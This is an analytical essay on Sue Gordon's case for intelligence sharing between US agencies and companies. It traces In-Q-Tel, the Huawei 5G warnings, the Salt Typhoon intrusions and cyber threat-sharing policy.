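# Sue Gordon on sharing intelligence with technology companies

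## Gordon's career and the founding of In-Q-Tel

Sue Gordon is a former US intelligence officer who argues that digital technology has made private companies targets of foreign governments and has also led them to make national security decisions, often without noticing. She concludes that intelligence agencies should tell companies more about the threats they face and learn more from them. She led the creation of In-Q-Tel, the nonprofit investment company that the CIA launched in 1999, and still cites it as a model for how agencies and companies can work together.

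Gordon spent her career in the intelligence community, the group of US agencies that collect and analyse intelligence. The CIA recruits spies abroad and writes analysis, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) works with maps and satellite images. The modern community dates from the National Security Act of 1947, which was a response to the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to a CIA historian quoted in *September 11 and the Imperative of Reform*, political leaders thought commanders and departments could have blunted the attack if they had shared their intelligence. They meant sharing between parts of the government. Today a director of national intelligence coordinates the agencies, and a principal deputy director is second in rank.

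An agency may show classified material only to people with a security clearance, which the government grants after a background check. In *Accelerating Technology for Intelligence Missions*, the contractor Booz Allen complains that intelligence contracts almost always set clearance levels and often admit only staff who already have them. Large defence firms employ cleared staff, but a start-up of ten engineers usually has none, so it cannot see the agency's problem or propose a solution.

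Gordon studied zoology, and the CIA hired her in 1980 to analyse biological warfare. According to Hannah Hofrichter's *Event Recap. "Susan Gordon"*, a summary of a talk Gordon gave in December 2024, that job disappeared and she moved to work on Soviet missiles. She stayed at the CIA for 29 years. From 1996 to 2000 she ran its office for analytic software, and she later headed its support directorate and its cyber centre. In 2015 she became deputy director of the NGA. MITRE's *Sue Gordon*, an official biography, credits her with helping to open geospatial intelligence services to the commercial market while she was there. She was principal deputy director of national intelligence from August 2017 to August 2019, and has since joined several company boards. In these posts she faced the same difficulty at different scales, as a buyer of software, a publisher of maps and a manager of the whole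 intelligence community.

### Why the CIA wanted a company outside itself

In the 1950s and 1960s the CIA advanced technology with the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes and the Corona satellites. By 1998 commercial firms led in computing, and the agency's systems were struggling with the volume of material it collected. Its buying procedures made it hard to catch up. Gordon told Erik German, in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (2025), that Silicon Valley firms "couldn't find their way into the CIA" because the system suited big defence contractors.

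Most of those procedures came from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchases. Rick Yannuzzi, who worked on the CIA's start-up team, wrote in the CIA's *In-Q-Tel* (2000) that smaller companies often refused government contracts because compliance cost too much. The two sides also distrusted each other. "They were a little crunchy and we were a little spooky," Gordon said in a 2024 podcast interview with the McCrary Institute, which works on cyber security policy. Gilman Louie, a video game designer who became In-Q-Tel's first chief executive, met suspicion from both sides. According to the summary of his interview in Stanford's *How The CIA Began Investing In Silicon Valley*, winning over intelligence officers was just as hard as winning over company founders.

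The idea began with Ruth David, the CIA's head of science and technology, who had come from Sandia, one of the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, backed her and in May 1998 announced a plan for an external nonprofit. By her own account, Gordon became involved that summer, when David and Tenet asked her, a "young GS15" (the top grade of the ordinary civil service pay scale), to work out what to do. Yannuzzi describes a small team of CIA employees who spent four months testing the concept on investors, executives and members of Congress. He names David, her deputy Joanne Isham and Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin who agreed to found the corporation, but not the rest of the team. The accounts are broadly consistent, with David supplying the concept, Gordon leading the work of turning it into a plan, and Augustine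 giving it a board and incorporating it in February 1999. Gordon also insisted on the "Q" in the name, after the gadget maker in the James Bond films.

Gordon says the CIA did not run In-Q-Tel as an in-house fund because it did not know how to make investments. It could also have used a federally funded research and development centre, an independent nonprofit that a university or similar body runs for a government sponsor. She objected that such a centre holds its own expert staff, while the CIA wanted to reach talent that would stay in the market. The fullest record of the choice is *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001), a review by Business Executives for National Security (BENS), a nonpartisan group of business leaders. The review emphasises a different objection, that research centres work closely with their government customers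 and grow bureaucratic, while the CIA wanted speed. A separate corporation could buy shares in companies, carry money over from year to year, pay salaries outside the civil service scale and avoid government acquisition rules.

### How In-Q-Tel works

The process starts with the CIA describing its needs in unclassified form, which Gordon says was "heresy" in 1998. A small CIA office, the In-Q-Tel Interface Center, asked the agency's eighty or more offices for their needs and interviewed about 100 specialists. It reduced the resulting 500 or so suggestions to thirty or forty unclassified problems, then cut the list further. The problems included detecting intruders on a network, browsing the internet without being observed, and combining geographic data from different sources. Christopher Tucker, one of In-Q-Tel's founders, said in AFCEA's *Intelligence Agency Seeds Technology Entrepreneurs*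 that the CIA had never before assembled its computing problems in unclassified form.

Gordon says the CIA gave In-Q-Tel "a bag of undifferentiated funds" without a specification, because In-Q-Tel's staff knew how to pick companies and the CIA did not. The first year's budget was about $28 million. Her account simplifies how In-Q-Tel began. BENS reports that In-Q-Tel first hired a contractor already familiar to the intelligence community to integrate existing products, with disappointing results. It then wrote specific requirements and invited bids, and SAIC, one of the CIA's traditional suppliers, won two of the projects. More than 250 small companies came forward with ideas only after newspapers described In-Q-Tel as the CIA's venture capital firm. The early failures support Gordon's point better than her own account does, because detailed requirements had attracted the contractors the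 CIA was trying to look beyond.

In-Q-Tel then takes a small stake in a company, pays it to adapt its product, or does both. According to In-Q-Tel's own slides, *Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology* (Rubinson, 2026), equity investments are $250,000 to $500,000 and development agreements are up to $5 million. Other investors put in money alongside In-Q-Tel, which does not take control of the company.

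Under the founding agreement, In-Q-Tel and its partner companies own what they invent. The government keeps a permanent licence to use the inventions for its own purposes at no further charge, though BENS found that the CIA could narrow those rights to close a deal. If a product proves useful, a CIA office buys it under a separate contract. Gordon describes the aim as keeping companies "alive long enough to be commercially viable", at which point the agency can buy from them like any other customer.

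A firm can get more than money from working with In-Q-Tel. German recounts a failure by Altaeros, a start-up that In-Q-Tel backed, which had built an unmanned blimp to carry a communications antenna. The blimp tore apart at a demonstration in front of a government agency. The agency suggested that Altaeros buy stronger fabric from one of the two suppliers the US military used, and the next version worked.

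Gordon concludes from such cases that government is good at "long time horizons, big problems and deep pockets," while companies work closely with the technology and can judge which product matches which problem. She thinks the arrangement rested on trust, and above all on the CIA's willingness to tell outsiders what worried it.

Many of Gordon's colleagues at the CIA hated In-Q-Tel's independence. Speaking in 2023 to the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, she recalled their fear that bad technology would enter the agency through a body it did not control. "We are very seldom protecting the technology," she answered, explaining that the secret is usually how it is used. The CIA still controlled that use and could always decline to buy.

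An adversary learns little from the fact that the CIA wants a database or a translation program, because banks and airlines want them too. The agency's list of problems is more revealing, since a careful reader could learn from it what the CIA cannot yet do. The CIA therefore removed classified items before anyone outside saw the list. Yannuzzi conceded that In-Q-Tel would still attract foreigners "with questionable motives", but the founders judged this risk manageable and similar to the one any technology firm runs with its trade secrets. A drawback of the filtering was that problems with no commercial counterpart, especially those of covert work, stayed with the CIA's internal offices.

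In Route Fifty's *CIA start-up will tough it out in commercial world* (2000), a speaker presenting the venture in Washington acknowledged that commercial customers might in turn distrust the CIA and avoid products it funded for fear of hidden trap doors. Gordon's distinction between a technology and its use would not reassure them.

### Results and critics

Yannuzzi said in advance that the venture would count as a failure if CIA managers did not accept and use the products, however well the companies did. Congress ordered an independent assessment almost at once. The CIA chose BENS to conduct it, and BENS convened thirty executives, several of whom were sceptical at first and asked why taxpayers should fund a competitor to private investors. The executives and their staff held more than 100 interviews over six months and reported in June 2001.

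The panel concluded that the model made sense and that the risk was worth taking. In-Q-Tel had looked at more than 750 business plans and chosen 23. Five technologies were available to the CIA for use or demonstration, and three pilots were running. The CIA used one product, an electronic briefing tool, to brief George W. Bush before he took office. In-Q-Tel's portfolio companies told the reviewers that they would not have considered an ordinary government contract, which directly supports Gordon's 1998 diagnosis.

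The reviewers also calculated that each dollar In-Q-Tel spent on investment and development had attracted $2.15 from others. That figure measures other investors' interest, not whether CIA analysts ever used the products.

The panel's findings on the CIA's use of In-Q-Tel's technology were unfavorable. According to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001), the panel's chairman said a new technology had to pass six boards and 130 process steps before the CIA would accept it. Analysts learned more about In-Q-Tel from the press than from their own agency. Congress, the CIA and In-Q-Tel each had a different idea of success. The panel advised against serving other agencies until In-Q-Tel had succeeded at the CIA. Gordon's argument is mostly about moving information and technology between government and business, but much of the trouble here began after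 the product had reached the CIA.

In-Q-Tel has since made more than 850 investments, according to Rubinson's count as of April 2026. Rubinson also lists many agencies that joined after the CIA, including the FBI in 2004, the NSA in 2009 and the Department of Energy in 2026. The company receives around $100 million of public money a year to invest. It does not publish its total spending, but German estimates from tax filings that it is at least $1.8 billion.

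Figures on adoption are much more limited. Dakota, a commercial data provider, says In-Q-Tel has moved over 500 technologies into active government use, but does not explain what counts as use or how long it lasted. New agencies keep signing up, which is perhaps better evidence because they presumably see some value in it, but this does not show what share of the investments proved useful to them.

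Gordon lists Google Earth, Palantir and Cloudera as In-Q-Tel's successes. Google Earth grew out of Keyhole, a mapping company that In-Q-Tel backed in 2003. According to In-Q-Tel, the mapping agency that later became the NGA was using Keyhole's software to support troops in Iraq within weeks. Palantir sells data analysis to the military and intelligence agencies and was worth about $250 billion in mid-2025. These companies are impressive, but Gordon, a founder of In-Q-Tel, chose them from a portfolio of more than 800 after their success was known. It is hard to establish whether they would have thrived without In-Q-Tel, because other investors backed many of the same firms and often followed its lead. Some founders are sure they needed In-Q-Tel. The maker of a microphone that fits over a back tooth told German that the device would not exist without In-Q-Tel, which is plausible for a product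 with such a small market.

Press criticism of In-Q-Tel has focused on who benefits from its investments. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2016 that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had a financial connection with a company it had funded. The article, written by Damian Paletta and reposted by SOFREP, also said that In-Q-Tel checked almost all its investment decisions with the CIA. This seems hard to reconcile with the original design, under which its deals didn't need CIA approval, and with Gordon's description of an agency that handed over the money and stepped back.

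In its defence, according to Business Insider, In-Q-Tel argued that finding the best technology takes people with deep ties to the industry. Trustees could recommend companies they had a stake in if they disclosed the tie and took no part in the decision. Such rules limit the abuse of a conflict of interest but don't remove the conflict. The legal scholar John Reinert goes further in *In-Q-Tel*. He favours joint research between government and business but objects to the form the CIA chose for it.

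Gordon has answered a narrower complaint, about the chief executive's $2 million salary. She told German that it is "far less than the CEO of Northrup Grumman makes" and that reporters "don't write the story of what exists because of it." The comparison with a defence contractor is fair as far as pay goes, but it has no bearing on the trustees' investments.

In-Q-Tel's record is only partly relevant to Gordon's wider argument. She told the McCrary Institute that a return to In-Q-Tel's approach could produce "some great solutions" to cyber threats, and she most wants to bring back the government's readiness to tell companies what it cares about. But the CIA told start-ups about its own needs, in a list it had time to clear of secrets, and the firms that listened stood to gain an investor and a customer. A warning about a foreign government's plans may expose the spy or the intercept behind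 it. It also loses value with every week of review, and a company that acts on it may have to give up a cheap supplier or a profitable contract.

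## Warning companies about Huawei and 5G

In 2019, Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, was the supplier US intelligence officials most wanted companies to avoid. Companies had long supported the government's security work, and Gordon, who was still in office, used the Huawei case to propose reversing those roles. She said in The Cipher Brief's *5 Questions for PDDNI Susan Gordon* that companies and local authorities would have to take more responsibility for protecting themselves, and that the intelligence agencies would support them "with more information and insight". The interview apparently dates from spring 2019, when she spoke at the outlet's conference.

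She described the history of the idea that same spring on *Policy on Purpose*, a podcast from the University of Texas's LBJ School. During the Second World War, she said, the government made the big decisions and companies served it. In the 1970s companies designed the solutions and the government kept the intellectual property. In-Q-Tel let companies keep the intellectual property. She suggested that the next step might be for companies to lead and the government to support them, though she called this "more theory than rule".

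Gordon argues that foreign governments attack companies because much of America's strength lies there. Companies have therefore become part of the threat surface, meaning everything an adversary can usefully attack. She had made much the same argument a year earlier, when, according to the Pacific Council's *The Intelligence Community is Vital in Age of Cyber Threats* (2018), a summary of a talk, she thought infrastructure and intellectual property needed protection more than the government did. The targets have since widened. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cites testimony by the former FBI director Christopher Wray that Chinese hackers are entering the systems that supply water, electricity and transport.

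Companies also make many of the decisions that determine how exposed the country is. Gordon calls both companies and private citizens national security decision-makers. In the United States Studies Centre interview, she gives the examples of a company that accepts money from an investor with a foreign agenda, moves part of its supply chain abroad or leaves its data unprotected, and a citizen deciding what to believe. People who make such decisions need the warnings that agencies used to reserve for officials. "You need to make different decisions. And we need to give you information," she said in remarks that C4ISRNET (2019) reported.

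This last step is the weakest, because a company that understands a threat may still have no reason to act on it. The company pays more to use another supplier, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of the country.

### The case against Chinese equipment

5G is the fifth generation of mobile networks, designed to connect cars, medical devices and factories as well as phones. Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE charged less for 5G equipment than their competitors. Gordon accepted that the products were good but objected that Beijing can compel Chinese companies to do what it wants. In C4ISRNET's *Intel officials warn of China’s growing threat to American tech secrets*, she said she worried not only about backdoors, or hidden ways into a device, but also that China could order a company to hand over data crossing its equipment. Robert Strayer, a State Department official, told VOA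 that this power comes from China's National Intelligence Law, among others. Telecoms Tech News (2019) noted that Huawei denied being under state control.

The argument concerns Chinese law, so a clean inspection of the equipment would not refute it. Gordon still makes this argument. In May 2026, she contrasted China's rules with the "bright line" between the US government and American companies, according to Raw Story's *'Like we've changed sides': Ex-chief appalled by Trump response to China cyberattacks* (2026). That line is less clear in telecoms than she implies, because US law requires carriers to build in a means of wiretapping for the police. But the police generally need a court order to use it, which supports her contrast with China.

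The agencies shared their assessment with policymakers, foreign allies, US companies, and state and local governments. Senior intelligence officials and members of Congress also met chief executives in classified sessions that focused on intellectual property theft and supply chain security.

The four largest US carriers, Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Sprint, agreed to keep Huawei and ZTE out of their 5G networks. Strayer said this meant the government did not need a legal ban. T-Mobile's chief executive, John Legere, told Congress "we will never use it in our 5G network", according to Shields (2019), in *T-Mobile CEO to Congress*.

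It is hard to say how much the intelligence contributed to this apparent success for Gordon's method, because the carriers had other reasons to agree. T-Mobile and Sprint wanted the government to approve their merger, and TechRadar's *T-Mobile & Sprint hope Huawei pledge will gain merger approval* describes their parent companies reconsidering Huawei with that in mind. According to Telecoms Tech News, lawmakers had also reportedly warned operators that they would lose government business and subsidies if they had contracts with Chinese manufacturers.

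The government soon stopped relying on persuasion. On 15 May 2019 President Trump signed an executive order that prepared a ban on Huawei equipment, and the Commerce Department restricted the company's access to American components. In November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, moved to stop them from spending certain federal subsidies on Huawei or ZTE equipment (Hill, 2019, *FCC blocks Huawei, ZTE gear from USF funding; requires rip and replace*).

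### Planning for dirty networks

Gordon did not expect the warnings to work everywhere. "You have to presume a dirty network," she told a conference at the University of Texas on 28 March 2019, meaning a network that contains equipment its users cannot trust. She told The Cipher Brief that this was because remote areas have little money and few suppliers, and because a 5G network connects so many devices that nobody could vouch for them all. Many foreign countries also already used Huawei's equipment and would probably keep buying it, according to *US braces for future 5G world largely built with mobile network gear*, a Washington Post article reprinted by the South China Morning Post.

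The plans included encryption, which makes data unreadable to the equipment carrying it, and segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. Encryption hides what people say but not necessarily whom they call, and it cannot stop a hostile supplier from shutting equipment down.

Forbes asked in a headline whether the United States had just conceded defeat to Huawei. That was unfair to Gordon, who wanted governments to pursue clean networks while also preparing for dirty ones. But the two messages interfere with each other, because an ally that hears that Washington can manage the risk of Huawei equipment abroad has less reason to pay more for another supplier's.

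Washington shared its assessment with allies and also put pressure on them. In March 2019 it threatened to share less intelligence with Germany if Berlin ignored its warnings, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *Codebook* (2019). Connecticut Public (2019) reported that by December Australia, New Zealand and Japan were blocking Huawei, while Britain and Canada remained open to a limited role for it.

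### Thin public evidence and Britain's change of mind

Some evidence against Huawei was public, although the company and its defenders complained that Washington had published little. Peter Harrell, a former State Department official, pointed the Senate to a detailed report on Huawei and ZTE that the House Intelligence Committee had published in October 2012. Britain had set up a centre to examine Huawei's products in 2010, and a speaker on the Technology Policy Institute's *The Costs and Benefits of Banning Huawei* said the centre's latest report had found many bugs in the code. Such bugs are dangerous because hackers from any country can exploit them, but they do not show that Beijing gave Huawei orders.

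Gordon's argument did not strictly need such proof, because it rested on what Beijing could demand. But a buyer weighing a guaranteed saving against a possible harm would want to know how likely the harm is. Chief executives could ask about this in a classified briefing, while a small rural carrier had to take the government's word.

Britain could judge Huawei better than most countries because it had its own test centre and close access to American intelligence, yet it in effect chose to manage a dirty network. In January 2020 it let its four biggest operators keep buying from Huawei and capped the share of such suppliers at 35 percent, the technology site TechYes reported.

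In July 2020 Britain reversed the decision. It banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The government's main stated reason was a new round of US sanctions, which cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology and left British experts unable to vouch for the replacement chips.

### The case for publishing intelligence

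Gordon's general answer to public doubt is to disclose more, and she told the United States Studies Centre how the agencies had come to accept this. After Edward Snowden revealed surveillance programmes in 2013, the agencies struggled to explain themselves because they were "so used to never talking about it". During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the NGA found that releasing its imagery and maps could help contain the disease. After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, was poisoned in England in 2018, officials revealed that Russia had used an advanced nerve agent, because otherwise they could not counter Moscow's version of events.

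Gordon also cites the unclassified assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which the agencies published because voters were the target. Later disclosures of Vladimir Putin's intentions, made before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, helped build a coalition and reached the public before Russia's account did. Gordon thinks sharing the truth before a false story spreads works better than correcting the story afterwards. She also argued in The Cipher Brief's *Sue Gordon on Speaking Truth to Power, Including the President* (2018) that technology makes secrets hard to keep anyway, and that this visibility helps open societies and hurts authoritarian ones.

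These are good examples of useful disclosure, but they differ from the Huawei case. The Ebola maps did not expose an adversary's plan. The Skripal and election disclosures explained things that had already happened. The Ukraine disclosures forecast an invasion that soon took place. The Huawei warning concerned a power that Beijing might use at some unknown time, perhaps secretly, so events might never show whether the warning was right. Also, none of the four disclosures required a company to give up a cheaper product.

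### How Huawei entered the market

In 2023 Gordon blamed American industry for part of the problem. She said that telecom companies, seeking efficiency, had walked away from "low-profit baseband communications" (apparently basic network equipment) and that China had taken it over. She wondered whether the companies would have decided differently if they had considered national security.

The history partly supports her. INSA, an association of intelligence professionals and contractors, says wireless manufacturing moved abroad because of foreign acquisitions and cheaper labour as well as falling profits. The best-known American manufacturers went to European buyers. Lucent merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens Networks in 2011.

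Beijing's support also helped Huawei keep its prices low. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Questions for the Record Submitted to Deputy Assistant Secretary Robert Strayer* (2019), Strayer pointed to low-interest or interest-free loans from state-owned banks. Even an American manufacturer that had thought hard about national security would have had to compete with those prices.

In the United States, Huawei's customers were mostly small rural carriers. Carri Bennet, the Rural Wireless Association's lawyer, told Congress that about a quarter of its members had Huawei equipment, mainly from purchases in 2010 and 2011, according to Next TV's *T-Mobile's Legere*. They chose it for its low cost, before anyone "knew it was a problem", she said in Inside Towers' *T-Mo’s Legere Pledges No Huawei, ZTE Gear in ‘New T-Mobile’*. The House committee's public report came out a year or more after those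 purchases. This strongly supports Gordon's view that companies need early warnings, although the carriers might not have paid more for other equipment even if they had known.

### The cost of taking the equipment out

Congress appropriated $1.9 billion to pay carriers to remove the equipment, but the approved costs came to $4.98 billion, so at first the FCC could cover only about 39.5 percent of them. A December 2024 law let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The agency repaid the loan with money from an auction of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026).

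The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) describes the program's status in June 2026. Carriers with two million customers or fewer had certified that 53 of their 126 projects were complete. Most had a deadline of 8 May 2026, and the FCC extended it for most of those that missed it. The FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims. Level 3, a larger company, has until May 2027, and its allocation covers less than 30 percent of its estimated costs.

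Although carriers had known about the threat for years, Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reported that only 13 projects were complete in December 2025. The jump after full funding arrived suggests that money was the main obstacle, though carriers also blamed supply delays, labour shortages and the weather.

### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024 the American press revealed that Chinese state hackers had broken into US phone companies, in a campaign analysts call Salt Typhoon. Laura Galante, the intelligence community's former cyber executive, told Congress that the hackers had breached at least nine major carriers. Lawfare names Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile among them. All three had promised to avoid Huawei, and T-Mobile had since absorbed the fourth carrier, Sprint.

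The hackers sought the dates, times and recipients of a large number of customers' calls and texts, according to Fortune (2024). They also targeted the wiretapping systems that carriers maintain for the police, The Cipher Brief reported. T-Mobile said it had detected an attack and that no customer information was at risk, according to ITPro's *Warning issued after Chinese hacker group breaches telco firms*.

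Avoiding Huawei prevents Beijing from gaining access through an order to the supplier, but China could evidently collect data from American networks in other ways. The Council on Foreign Relations had warned in 2019 that excluding Huawei from networks would not by itself secure them. After the intrusions, Gordon's advice to presume a dirty network looks sounder than the carriers' pledge, although she was mainly thinking of untrusted equipment. The pledge may still have helped, since Huawei equipment might have given Beijing similar access with less effort.

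The Salt Typhoon hacks are a bigger problem for the idea that agencies will supply the warnings. The campaign surprised many of its investigators, the security expert Dmitri Alperovitch said in a speech reported by Cybersecurity Dive. The government has since dissolved the joint government-industry board that examined major incidents, including this one, according to testimony by Galante (2025). In December 2025 officials and companies were still working out how carriers should defend themselves, Decipher's *Government, Private Sector Officials Mull Telecom Security Woes* (2025) reported. That month Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the agencies were giving him conflicting assessments of whether the hackers could still reach the carriers' data. "I believe they're still inside," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned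 remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025).

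## Sharing cyber threat information in both directions

Gordon thinks the government and companies each see part of an attack, so her case for sharing holds even when the agencies don't see an attack first, as apparently happened with Salt Typhoon. While still in office, she told the Symantec Government Symposium that the government has unmatched global reach and a rich tradition of analysis, while companies have more data and more specific data, MeriTalk reported. A company sees the failed log-ins and strange files on its own machines, but an agency may have watched the same attackers in other countries. Gordon said that cooperation would help both sides predict attacks as well as fight them, because the combined data might show patterns that neither could find alone.

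### Network addresses and intent

In an interview released on 10 July by the McCrary Institute's *Cyber Focus* (2024), Gordon recalled when collaboration meant the government sharing "some IP address", the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Such an address is a threat indicator, a technical trace that others can use to detect an attack. She said the two sides had grown beyond that "because that just wasn't enough". She most wants the agencies to add intent, meaning what an adversary wants to achieve and against whom.

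She had put this to Congress on 10 February 2021, at a House Homeland Security Committee hearing on cyber threats. Two months earlier, investigators had discovered that hackers, believed to be from Russian intelligence, had entered government and company networks, partly through software made by the network management firm SolarWinds. Gordon's *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2021) offered six principles. Solutions cannot be exclusively federal, governmental or American, and they cannot be exclusively technical. They cannot serve only well-funded organisations, and they cannot focus on one organisation at a time. Agencies must share intelligence more widely, "especially about intent". Finally, everyone must be open about the problem.

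Gordon also explains in her statement why knowing an attacker's intent matters more against some attackers than others. An opportunist will often give up if a company takes basic security measures, but a foreign state with massive resources and patience will keep trying. Gordon thinks a defender can stop such a state only by understanding what it is after and constantly managing the risk.

Suppose a company that runs a gas pipeline receives a malicious network address from the government. It can block traffic to and from that address and search its records for any machine that has already contacted it. If it finds one, it can disconnect the machine and look for damage. This takes little time, and software can do most of it. But the attacker can move to a new address, and a search that finds nothing shows only that nobody used the old one against this company.

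Now suppose the company also learns that a foreign government wants to be able to stop gas reaching the country's ports during a military crisis. The pipeline controls then matter more than the customer database. The company can separate those controls from its office network, check which suppliers can reach them remotely and practise running the pipeline by hand. It can also look for an intruder who steals nothing and waits, and it can warn the ports. It still needs the address to find out which machine the attacker has already entered.

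Gordon drew a similar contrast in the McCrary Institute interview, between a company that mainly needs to protect its data and one that mainly needs to keep operating. Neither can protect everything, so they should spend their money differently. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, made a related point to the House committee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives record. He said an attacker's goal matters because an intruder must complete a series of steps to reach it, and a defender who knows the steps can choose the easiest one to block.

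A company can also defeat an attacker without knowing its intent. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security firm CrowdStrike, told the committee that intruders needed more than four hours on average to get from their first foothold to the rest of a network. A defender who could find and remove them within an hour would stop them, whatever their intent. He said Palo Alto Networks, another security firm, had contained the SolarWinds intruders before they did any damage. This is a good argument for speed, but few organisations are that fast. Daniel said the SolarWinds campaign gave Russia access to unclassified government networks for more than nine months. A warning about intent is most useful earlier, when a company is deciding which systems to watch most closely.

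Both kinds of information may do little for the poorest organisations, which would still lack the money for new computers. Just before the hearing, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, had reported that someone had remotely changed the chemical settings at the town's water plant. Christopher Krebs, the former director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which works with companies on cyber defence, said Oldsmar's weak security was probably typical because such utilities lack money. Gordon suggested giving poorer localities access to shared cloud computing, so that they would have fewer systems of their own to maintain.

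### What each side holds back

Gordon told the McCrary Institute that the partnership was still incomplete because the government did not share enough about intent and companies did not trust it to avoid over-regulating them if they confided in it. She imagines a company replying to a government warning, "I know how to protect myself. You don't have to tell me how to," and in return telling the government exactly what is happening on its network.

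Gordon admitted to the House committee that sharing intelligence about adversaries' intent is "anathema" to her former colleagues, who regard it as their "most closely guarded advantage". They have good reason, because sharing it could expose spies and intercepts. A malicious address is easier to publish because it appears on victims' machines.

Some statements about adversaries' intent are safe to share because they are general. In the 2024 interview, Gordon said that Russia uses cyber attacks to undermine democracies, while China mostly seeks economic gain but also wants a foothold in critical infrastructure in case of war. She said Iran pursues its regional interests and North Korea tries to get around sanctions. A company could use this to plan its defences for the next few years, but it would not learn whether anyone was planning to attack its industry this winter. Gordon's testimony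 does not settle how specific the warnings should be, and more useful warnings will usually be harder to release.

Gordon's best example of agencies sharing information in both directions is election security. She told the committee that CISA's work on it, which brought intelligence and law enforcement together with state and local officials, was a "really good model". Krebs said his staff had worked through dozens of ways an attacker could disrupt an election and planned defences against each. He also said US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, had found lists of targets in attacks on elections in Ukraine and elsewhere, which could help defenders at home. He wanted similar groups for the fifteen to twenty most important national functions. But election officials can cooperate more easily than rival banks or phone companies could, because they don't compete for customers and they work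 towards a fixed date.

Agencies may also keep software flaws they find secret so that they can use them to break into foreign networks. Ritchie Torres, a congressman from New York, asked Gordon whether the country had favoured attack over defence for too long. She said agencies had looked for an offensive advantage in the early days but had since shifted towards defence. She gave no figures, so it is difficult to judge how far they had shifted.

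The SolarWinds case shows how much the government can depend on a company's willingness to disclose a breach. FireEye, a security firm, revealed that the hackers had breached its network through SolarWinds software. Alperovitch said no law had required this disclosure and that without it the government might not have learned of the attack for many months. Other victims shared very little, and some had not admitted that the hackers had targeted them. He wanted Congress to make major companies report technical indicators of attempted breaches to CISA. That would produce more reports than Gordon's appeal to trust, though companies may send only what the law requires.

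Another obstacle, Krebs said, is that contracts between federal agencies and their software suppliers often bar the suppliers from telling anyone else about an incident. He had heard that after some recent hacks, CISA asked suppliers for information, the suppliers referred CISA to their agency customers, and those agencies did not always hand the information over. Better contracts would fix this without changing what the intelligence community keeps secret.

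### The accounting comparison

Gordon asked the committee whether it was time for "generally accepted security principles", because she was not satisfied with leaving basic security to each organisation's choice. Her model was financial regulation. She said that after the stock market crash of 1929, the country recognised that what happened inside companies affected national security. It set up the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the private sector helped establish common accounting principles.

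She returned to the idea after publishing *America's Cyber-Reckoning* (2022) in *Foreign Affairs* with her Harvard colleague Eric Rosenbach. The essay begins with the catastrophic cyber attacks that officials had predicted a decade earlier and that never came. In an NPR interview about the essay, reproduced in KUER's *How the U.S. can be better prepared against cybersecurity threats* (2022), Gordon said the government had prepared for foreign militaries to attack its institutions. The attackers had instead hit targets outside that plan, such as SolarWinds, the fuel company Colonial Pipeline and the city of Atlanta.

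Under Gordon's proposal, an independent public body would set standards for cyber security, and industry would work out practices to meet them. The results would then be measured and the rules enforced. She told the McCrary Institute that the government finds it hard to write detailed practices, and that companies cannot know how much security is enough without a common standard.

Gordon has a commercial interest in this. Just before making the comparison in 2024, she disclosed that she sits on the board of SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' cyber security. She praised its ratings because they let a company "see so you can measure, so you can act." A rule requiring companies to measure their security would probably bring rating firms more customers. She also sits on the boards of other government contractors. The proposal could still be good, but her view of what ratings can achieve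 needs support from people with no financial interest in them.

The comparison is also limited because attackers can study a security standard and look for whatever it leaves out, whereas the past earnings and spending that an auditor checks do not change in response to the audit. Gordon partly accepts this. She says companies must comply with standards but that you "can't comply your way out of it", and she wants companies to keep reassessing their risks and to rehearse for disruption.

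Enforcement may also discourage companies from confiding in the government, as she hopes they will, because they fear regulation and she is proposing more of it. Daniel told the committee that clear standards could make companies more open. A firm that knows it has taken reasonable care has less to fear from a lawsuit and so less reason to hide an incident. This seems right for firms that meet the standard, but a firm that has fallen short would have an extra reason to keep quiet unless the law protected what it reported. Krebs suggested something similar, a review after each major breach that would be "almost a no-fault exercise" and would share its lessons without naming the victim.

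Gordon told NPR that if the government wants companies to admit breaches, it must say more about what it knows and name the attackers faster. She said that attacks by the same route have declined when it has done so quickly, but she gave no examples. Alperovitch's testimony casts doubt on this. He could not think of a major attack in the previous ten years that had gone unattributed, and the Justice Department had brought charges over hacking linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, yet all four were still attacking American networks. Naming attackers may help victims understand what happened even if it does not deter further attacks.

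### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress had already addressed part of the companies' fear in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), passed after the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. CNAS (2026) explains that the 2015 Act protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats with federal agencies. Nobody can obtain that information through a public records request, and regulators cannot use it against the company in their proceedings. If the company sends it through designated channels at the Department of Homeland Security, the Act also shields the company from lawsuits over sharing it. Other protections reduce antitrust risk, which might otherwise make rivals wary of exchanging information.

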